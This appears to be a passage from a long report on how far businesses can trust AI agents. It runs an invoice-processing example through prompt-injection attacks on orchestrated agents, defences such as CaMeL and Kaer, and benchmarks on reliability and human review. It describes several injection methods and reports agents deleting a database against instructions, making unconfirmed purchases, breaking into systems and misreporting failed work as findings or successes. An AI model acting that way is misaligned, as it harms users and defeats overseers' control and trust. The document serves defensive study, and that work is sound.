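Models have become better at resisting such text, but none resists it completely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company shouldn't expect these same rates, because contestants could retry freely, unlike a supplier who sends one invoice. But even at 0.5%, an attacker would have an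 even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 attempts, if the attempts were independent.

### Why orchestration widens the problem

The worker that reads invoice 212 may have no access to payments, but the orchestrator reads its report. If the report repeats the claim about a new bank account, the orchestrator may conclude that the plan lacks a step and assign another worker to update the supplier's record. That worker never sees the invoice, only an ordinary instruction from the orchestrator, so it has no reason to refuse. The payment then goes to the new account, because the specification requires paying the account in the supplier's record.

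In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov treat this as a separate kind of attack because it targets the orchestration layer and the messages between agents instead of one agent's reasoning. They found that it could succeed even when earlier kinds of injection failed against the same models and frameworks.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

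In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models. They instead propose restricting agents so that any untrusted text they read cannot trigger harmful actions.

One simple design for tasks with several steps has the agent list its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, and the software allows no others. If the plan is to read today's calendar and email it to the user's boss, text planted in the calendar can't add a second recipient, but it can still change the email's contents.

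Another of their patterns gives each document to a separate model that has no dangerous tools and can return only a restricted answer, such as whether the file is an invoice. A hostile file can then do little more than cause its own misclassification. This is a reason to reconsider the batches of twenty in the invoice job, since small print on one invoice could affect how a worker handles the other nineteen in the same context.

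CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), takes these ideas further by having the planner write a program. For one invoice, a simplified version might look like this:

```
invoice = read_file("invoice_212.pdf")
fields  = extract(invoice, ["order_number", "quantity", "total"])
order   = get_order(fields.order_number)
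receipt = get_receiving_report(fields.order_number)
account = get_supplier_account(order.supplier)
if matches(fields, order, receipt):
    pay(account, fields.total)
else:
    report_exception(invoice)
```

The system works in four steps:

1. A *privileged* model writes the program from the company's request and the descriptions of the tools. It never reads an invoice.
2. Ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program line by line. Nothing in an invoice can add a line.
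3. Where the program needs somebody to read free text, as in `extract`, the interpreter calls a *quarantined* model, which has no tools. Planted text can make this model return a wrong total, but the model can't act on an instruction.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and which other values it depends on. Before every tool call, it checks the arguments against the company's policies.

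The last step matters when the program itself has a flaw. Suppose the privileged model had written a line that pays the account printed on the invoice. The plan would be fixed and free of injected steps, yet any supplier could redirect the money. A policy requiring the account number to come from the company's supplier records would block the call. The rules on tool calls described earlier could test whether an account is on file, but a rule based on provenance also works for values that have no list to check against, such as the text of an email.

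Even with a fixed program, an attacker can influence which branch runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this *branch steering*. In the paper's tests with browser agents, an agent clicked on an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice because its plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices. In the program above, false figures on an invoice could trigger the payment branch, but only if they also matched the order and the receiving report.

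### What a fixed plan costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks. They reported that it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Later groups found that CaMeL reduced task completion much more. *AgentSys* (2026) reported that the completion rate without attacks fell from 63.5% to 30.0% with CaMeL, and *SecureClaw* (2026) reported that CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks. No attack succeeded against CaMeL in either of these later tests.

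Both of those papers propose rival defences, and both had to reproduce or adapt CaMeL for their own setups. Small differences in setup can matter a great deal. For example, CaMeL's privileged model must write code to handle a tool's output before that output exists, so it needs an exact description of the output's format. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit the format, which matters less to an ordinary agent because it can read the output.

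AgentDojo also suits fixed plans unusually well. Only 6 of its 97 tasks require any planning during the run, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). That paper introduces 60 tasks that all require it, and on these, defences that rely on an initial plan, including CaMeL, lost much of their usefulness.

The central difficulty for orchestration is that delayed decomposition depends on letting findings change the plan, which CaMeL's defence works by preventing. For example, HTN-Orchestrate found four names and then planned a search for one of them. An attacker who controlled the web page with those names could have influenced what the system did next.

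The tasks that most need a flexible plan may also be the easiest to attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) grouped tasks by how much they leave for the agent to decide. On banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time in the most open group, 23.2% in the middle group and 13.9% when the request specified everything.

One compromise is to write the alternatives in advance. Foerster and colleagues had the planner produce a complete branching program before the agent looked at the screen. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. The team reports keeping up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. On a single attempt, the figure was 28%. Many computer tasks are predictable enough for this approach, but a planner can't write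 a branch for every name that a search might return.

For the invoice job, a company can split the work by how predictable it is. The program above handles all the ordinary invoices. An invoice with no order number needs a search, but the worker that does it can have read-only access and return only one order number. The harness then checks that number against the supplier's open orders.

### When protected agents talk to each other

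Giving every agent its own copy of CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. They asked the team to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction.

The first two agents behaved correctly, because their privileged models never saw the database's contents. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent treats messages from the orchestrator as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted text as a trusted instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. They also prove that any hierarchy of two or more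 agents with an untrusted data source is vulnerable to it on at least one request, if the agents can pass tool results to one another.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each handoff into a message that contains only trusted instructions and a set of named variables that carries everything derived from tool results. The receiving agent's privileged model can write "send the content to the recipient" without access to either value. The interpreter enforces the split by rejecting any message that depends on a tool's output.

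Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark's attacks were fairly weak, since none of the 949 succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence. The case for multi-CaMeL therefore rests more on its design than on the drop from 0.2% to 0.0%. The current software does not fully implement that design, because the interpreter it inherits from CaMeL misses some indirect dependencies between values.

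On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The stricter handoffs lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. Better planners apparently lose less when they have to plan without seeing untrusted data.

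### Replanning from a fixed list of reasons

*Kaer*, a system by Mallick, Rose and colleagues (November 2026), lets the plan change during the run but controls what can change it. It assumes that the orchestrator, the planner and the tools are trustworthy and that any worker may be hostile. Workers can't message one another. The orchestrator runs the subtasks one at a time and passes results between them, and a gateway blocks any tool call that the current subtask doesn't permit.

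The harness has to enforce such permissions outside the plan, because telling a model what it can't do doesn't stop it. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes four incidents in which test agents broke into real systems. The agents had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic believes that isolating the test environments as intended would have prevented the incidents.

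In Kaer, let subtask $S_j$ have worker $A_j$ and permissions $K_j$. A plan is valid only if

$$K_j \subseteq C(A_j), \qquad K_j \subseteq C_T \cup X_j, \qquad A_j \in F(A_i)\ \text{whenever } S_j \text{ reads the output of } S_i.$$

Here $C(A_j)$ is what the worker can do, $C_T$ is what the user allowed for the whole task, $X_j$ is any extra permission the user has granted for this subtask, and $F(A_i)$ is the set of workers that may receive $A_i$'s output. Every result except the last must also feed a later subtask.

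When a subtask fails, the planner receives the reason only through 13 fixed *failure templates*, such as "input artifact absent" or "capability not granted". It receives no text that a worker wrote. It then proposes a repair using any of seven operations: run the subtask again, reword its instructions, change its permissions, change its worker, insert a subtask, remove one, or change which results a subtask receives. Finished subtasks stay as they are. The orchestrator accepts the new plan only if it is valid, and limits the number of repairs.

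One of the test tasks is to extract fields from 12 PDF invoices when the usual document reader is broken. If workers could explain failures in their own words, a hostile one could report the broken reader and add that the fix is to run a particular script. In Kaer, a worker can only select a template to report the failure, and the planner works out for itself which other worker could read the files.

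Mallick and colleagues wrote 14 tasks that require a change of plan and 14 goals for an attacker who controls the worker that reads files. They compared Kaer with Magentic-One, an undefended orchestrator that reads every reply, and with ControlValve, which sets the allowed sequences of agents and instructions before the run. For each model, they ran each system 820 times with an attack and 70 times without.

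| System | GPT-5.6-Sol: attacks blocked | GPT-5.6-Sol: tasks completed | GPT-5.6-Terra: attacks blocked | GPT-5.6-Terra: tasks completed | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: attacks blocked | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 35.0% | 91.4% | 47.8% | 78.6% | 50.1% | 84.3% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% | 54.3% | 80.4% | 34.3% | 78.7% | 54.3% |
| Kaer with free-text failure reports | 75.7% | 74.3% | 76.3% | 60.0% | 72.3% | 51.4% |
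| Kaer | 92.3% | 64.3% | 88.0% | 65.7% | 79.9% | 41.4% |

Comparing the last two rows shows the effect of the templates alone. With GPT-5.6-Sol, the templates reduced successful attacks from 199 to 63 and completed tasks from 52 to 45. Kaer still completed far fewer tasks than Magentic-One. On most of the tasks it couldn't solve, a worker had learned something the planner needed, such as where the data was, but no template could express it.

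The attacks that still succeeded mostly avoided the planner. A hostile worker can report success and hide an instruction in its output, which the orchestrator passes to the next worker. Kaer doesn't protect that worker, but multi-CaMeL would pass the output as a variable that the next worker's privileged model never receives. A hostile worker can also do nothing and report that it finished. With GPT-5.6-Sol, this worked 34% of the time against Kaer and never against Magentic-One, whose orchestrator reads the replies.

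An attack also counted as successful if it got a subtask reassigned to another worker, which happened in 23% of those trials. This probably overstates the harm, since only one worker in each test was hostile, and a company would often want to take work away from that worker.

Mallick and colleagues then added a model that checks each successful result against the subtask's instructions. Text planted in a result could fool this model, but the model can only accept the result or choose a failure template, and a hostile worker could already cause either outcome. When the hostile worker always reported success, the check raised the share of attacks blocked from about 87% to 96.8% with both GPT models. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the check also raised the number of completed tasks from 29 to 38 out of 70, because that model's non-hostile workers often reported success on faulty work.

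An attacker who knows the templates still has some influence. A worker could repeatedly claim that an input is missing until the planner connects it to other workers' results. The policy on who may receive which output limits what the worker can collect, and every false claim uses some of the repair budget. Mallick and colleagues describe this attack but do not measure how often it works.

### Free of injected instructions and still wrong

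These defences guarantee that a plan has a trustworthy origin, but such a plan can still produce a wrong result. In several runs by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a worker couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a nearby machine or period. The orchestrator's program had no check for this and carried on. In one of Kaer's tasks, a summary of a month's customer complaints, the first plan left out some of the sources. Every subtask succeeded, so nothing triggered a repair.

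An attacker can exploit the same gap without planting any instruction. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against leading defences, while false data disguised as trusted data succeeded up to 50% of the time. A dishonest supplier may not need the disguise. If an invoice bills for 50 units when 45 arrived, it contains no instruction for a defence to block, and only comparing it with the receiving report will stop the payment.

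## What is known about reliability in companies

A company that delegates its weekly invoices to an AI system needs it to work every week. Most benchmarks run each task once and report the average score, which can hide large differences in consistency.

Suppose an agent completes task $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt. Over $T$ tasks, its average success on one attempt and its average success on all of $k$ attempts are

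$$\text{pass}^1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i^{\,k}.$$

A less strict measure, pass@$k$, counts a task as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. The table compares two imaginary agents on 100 tasks.

| | 80% success on every task | Always succeeds on 80 tasks, never on the other 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 80% | 80% |
| All four attempts | 41% | 80% |
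| All eight attempts | 17% | 80% |
| At least one of four attempts | 99.8% | 80% |

A company using the agent on the right can find the 20 tasks that always fail and give them to people. The agent on the left may fail at any task on any day, so the company has to check every result. Retries would fix most of this agent's failures if the checks catch them.

Real agents fall between having the same chance of success on every task and always completing some tasks while always failing the rest. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters completed 81.6% of tau2-bench's retail tasks on one attempt and 56.1% on all four attempts. The second figure would have been 44% if the model had the same chance on every task. In 2024, GPT-4o completed 61% of the original tau-bench's retail tasks on one attempt and 25% on all eight attempts, according to Khanal and colleagues. Equal chances would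 have given 2%, so it must have nearly always completed some tasks and nearly always failed others.

Agents with similar average success rates can differ in how consistently they succeed. *Incident-Arena* (2026) tests agents on software incidents such as failing deletes and exhausted job queues. On eleven of these incidents, with three attempts at each, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22 of 33 attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 23. GPT-6 Astra got four incidents right all three times, and Opus 5.5 got six. This gap of two incidents could easily be luck, but a company relying on either agent would see it fail at incidents it had handled before.

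Companies process many different invoices, so they also need to know whether an agent that can handle one invoice can handle the next. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) measured this with ten versions of each type of task on ServiceNow, a platform for office workflows. The paper's tool-use agents completed at least one version of 33% to 55% of the task types, depending on the model, but never completed all ten versions of any type. An agent that used GPT-5.4 and a command line completed all ten versions for 45.5% of the types.

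### Whether reliability has kept pace with capability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four dimensions that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest of which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from tau-bench. The researchers left out tau-bench's other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them.

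| Dimension | Question | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated attempts give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost? | Low for all models. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. |
| Robustness | Does the agent still succeed if a tool fails, a data format changes or somebody rewords the request? | Most models coped well with failures and new formats, but many still did worse after a rewording. |
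| Predictability | Does the agent's stated confidence match its success rate, and is it higher for right answers than wrong ones? | The match improved. The ability to tell right from wrong improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA. |
| Safety | How often does the agent break a rule, and how serious is the harm? | Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. |

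The researchers measure how consistent an agent's results are by averaging $(2p_i - 1)^2$ over the tasks, where $p_i$ is the agent's success rate on task $i$. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores 0.36, while one that always succeeds on 80 tasks and never on the rest scores 1. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, because the measure is meant to be independent of how often the agent succeeds.

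Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but a combined score for the first three dimensions rose only a little. The gains were moderate on tau-bench and close to zero on GAIA. The combined score probably overstates the gap for a business, because it includes robustness to tool failures, where most models had little room left to improve, and marks down agents that reach the same result by different steps. An agent that reads the receiving report before the order on Monday and after it on Tuesday would lose points, although the company may not care. The company would certainly care, however, that agents also varied from one attempt to the next in whether they got the right result.

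Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time but causes great damage the other 1% would otherwise score high.

### Scores on business tasks

Agents have improved fastest on the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 240 projects collected mostly from freelancers. The projects include floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Trained graders compare the agent's work with the professional's, and count it as a success if it is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. The graders agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

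In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, the record was 15.8%, held by Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the rise comes from a better test setup. In the July tests, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications for each project, and a separate critic agent sent work back for revision. But Fable 5.1 scored only 17.9% in Anthropic's table, so the latest increase probably comes mostly from the model. The agents tested in July did no worse on longer projects, unlike in the coding tasks discussed earlier.

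The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human graders with an agent that opened both pieces of work and judged them as a client would. The researchers adjusted the agent to match human verdicts on older AI models. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. Even if the agent accepted every project that people did, about two thirds of the work it accepted was not good enough. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures, which a grader can notice only by opening and inspecting the 3D model.

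A high score on the index would not show that agents can do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, but someone who handles invoices has to ask the warehouse about missing goods and suppliers about unexpected charges.

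Agents do about as well on a set of business workflows called AutomationBench. In Anthropic's table, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scores 51.4%. Agents do much better in customer service when the rules are short. Sierra, which created tau-bench, says leading models now routinely pass 80% of the benchmark's airline, retail and telecom tasks on one attempt. A program checks the final database, so these scores can include the corrupt successes described earlier.

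In March 2026, Sierra added tasks in which the agent first has to find the relevant policy in a large knowledge base. GPT-5.2 passed 25.5% of these on one attempt and 9.3% on all four attempts. Giving agents the right documents raised the best score only to about 40%, so most of the difficulty was in applying the policies. Later models more than doubled the share passed on all four attempts but still failed about 60% of the tasks, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*.

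The research group Epoch AI tested agents on its own employees' work, such as planning experiments and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the results by the standards for staff and required the agent to meet all of them. In October 2026, the leading agents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The test had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that these two newer agents also fell short of the standard in November.

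Work that meets 65% of the criteria doesn't save 65% of the labour, because someone still has to find its faults. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a main finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the conclusions would have had no reason to doubt them.

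### Damage from repeated edits

Delegated work can also go wrong gradually. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields of work, using pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into files by type of expense, then, in a fresh session, merges them back by date. A perfect model would restore the original ledger exactly.

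A program for each field compares a document's contents before and after editing. In a recipe, it treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as the same but counts 800 g as a serious error. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents scored 80.9% for similarity to the originals, Claude Opus 4.6's scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4's scored 71.5%. Most models could edit Python code almost without loss, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields.

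GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5% and 91.1% after two edits but 48.3% and 64.1% after 20, so a short trial would have been a poor guide to their later performance. Tools for reading files and running code didn't improve scores. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3% with them, slightly lower than without.

Newer models probably do less damage, and the basic tools in this test lacked safeguards that a good harness could add. Nothing compared the document with its earlier version between edits. For a ledger, a program could compare the number of entries and their total, which would catch a lost payment but not one that the model had filed under the wrong expense.

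### How companies run these systems

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed 306 practitioners. They based their main results on 86 systems in production or a pilot. Of the systems with data on steps, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used fixed workflows. One team's agent prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment. It always looks up coverage, reviews whether the treatment is necessary and identifies risks, in that order, and makes its own choices only within each step. Another team's agent investigates software failures but can only write a report for an engineer. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it used an isolated environment and tested the results strictly.

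Human review was the most common way to evaluate agents, named by 74% of respondents, followed by LLM judges (52%) and fixed rules (42%), though only 31 people answered this question. Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge also used human reviewers. Experts checked the results where the judge's confidence was low, plus a random sample of the rest. Three quarters of the teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. Some of them could not get quick feedback. The insurance team, for instance, might learn of a mistake only when it caused a financial loss or delayed a patient's approval.

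Pan and colleagues found many participants through their own contacts and events, and they warn against treating these percentages as estimates for all companies. They collected the data between April and November 2025, when the best agent on the Remote Labor Index still failed 97.5% of projects. Companies may let agents run for longer now.

More recent surveys suggest that many companies are still wary of removing human approval. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on two surveys by the news site VentureBeat about whether companies let agents change live systems based on automated checks alone. Among respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents, the share allowing this for some changes, or building towards it within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human review for the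 foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them from organisations with autonomous agents. Even in a random sample of 118, the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine points. Each survey drew a separate group of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so the samples were not random. The August group included more people with the final say over AI purchases, but the share also fell among those people, from 88% to 61%.

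The share that used OpenAI's evaluation tools also rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies seldom adopt software that fast, so the two groups probably differed in other ways too, and the apparent trend may not be real. The August answers are more informative. In the August survey, 32% of organisations with autonomous agents already allowed some unreviewed changes. Of those that tested agents before release, 61% had seen an agent or another AI feature pass its tests and then cause a failure for customers within the past year.

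Rabanser and colleagues cite two well-known failures from 2025. In one, reported by Business Insider, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. In the other, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the required confirmation from the user. Controls outside the model could have prevented both, for example a database account without permission to delete and a payment tool that works only after the user confirms.

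### What human approval costs

Human reviewers make mistakes like any other verifier, and their time is expensive. Review is worthwhile only if it takes much less effort than doing the work.

Let $w$ be the cost of doing a task by hand, $e$ the share of tasks people get wrong, $a$ the agent's cost and $v$ the cost of the review. Let $q$ be the share of the agent's results that are correct, $d$ the share of wrong results that the reviewer detects, and $L$ the cost of a mistake that gets through. If the reviewer never rejects good work and redoes rejected work correctly, the average costs per task are

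$$\text{by hand} = w + eL, \qquad \text{delegated} = a + v + (1-q)\bigl[d\,w + (1-d)L\bigr].$$

In an invented example, staff time costs $40 an hour, and processing an invoice by hand takes six minutes, with mistakes in 1% of cases. An agent costs 20 cents per invoice and is right 90% of the time. An undetected mistake costs $50.

| Cost per invoice | By hand | Two-minute review that detects 80% of mistakes | 20-second review that detects 20% |
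|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | – | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Doing or reviewing the work | $4.00 | $1.33 | $0.22 |
| Redoing rejected work | – | $0.32 | $0.08 |
| Undetected mistakes | $0.50 | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| Total | $4.50 | $2.85 | $4.50 |

The careful review saves $1.65 per invoice, but it would stop saving money if it took more than about four and a half minutes or if an undetected mistake cost more than about $215. The hasty review saves nothing, and the loss would be easy to overlook because staff would appear to be working faster.

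A backlog makes hasty reviews likely. At two minutes each, 400 invoices take one person more than 13 hours to review, but the agents have to finish within eight. People also become less careful as they go, as participants did when reviewing plans in the study by He and colleagues. A company can measure this by planting invoices with known mistakes among the real ones and counting how many the reviewer catches. The harness must block payment of these test invoices whatever the reviewer decides.

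Even on larger projects, little money is left for review. The median price of a freelance project on the Remote Labor Index is $200. If an agent succeeds 41.3% of the time, each attempt costs $50 (the default budget in the July tests), and a professional redoes every failure at full price, the average cost is $167 before any review. That leaves $33 for reviewing work that would take a professional 11.5 hours to do. More would be left if the professional could reuse part of the failed attempt.

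Companies can save time by reviewing only some results. Using the agent's confidence to choose them works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. If an agent reports 80% confidence on every invoice and is right 80% of the time, its confidence matches its overall accuracy, but a reviewer can't tell which invoices to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' ability to report lower confidence when they are wrong had not improved on GAIA.

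A second model may not pick out the right cases for people to check either. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports on a test of how agents apply company policies. When models from different developers both failed a task, they had made at least one identical error 71% of the time, against 30% expected by chance. A company should therefore have people check every large payment and every change to a supplier's details, along with a random sample of the rest, which can reveal mistakes that all the models share.

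### Wide delegation or narrow workflows

AI developers recommend delegating more work to their models. Anthropic presents Fable 5.2 as suited to ambiguous projects that last for days, and says that in its tests the model coordinated hundreds of other agents, sometimes more than a thousand, and checked its own work. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI recommends the model for routine office tasks such as filling in forms and updating customer records. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

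Both companies sell these models, but the speed of improvement supports their argument. A company that designed its workflow around the agents of October 2025 may now have people doing work that an agent could finish. Fixed workflows also leave unusual cases to people.

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed chose narrow workflows, giving up some capability to get predictable behaviour. Newer models did not always help, because an upgrade could break a workflow built around an older model. Some teams kept the old model running alongside the new one. Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement may last as a design principle and not only as a stopgap.

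Rabanser and colleagues argue that how reliable an agent needs to be should depend on how much it does alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but it is unacceptable where its output takes effect immediately. They suggest that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into production.

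Their approach fits the evidence better than a single decision about how far to trust agents on all tasks. The developers' scores mostly come from one attempt per task, so they show what an agent can do but not how consistently it can repeat it. The practitioners' caution partly reflects older models. Companies can find out how far to trust an agent with each kind of task by running it repeatedly on their own past cases.

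Epoch AI now partly automates making basic charts in its daily work. Hong and colleagues dropped this task from their test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. That is reliable enough for charts, since an editor can see a bad one at a glance and ask for another. A company needs a much lower error rate before it lets agents pay ordinary invoices without approval, and it should still send any invoice with new bank details to a person.
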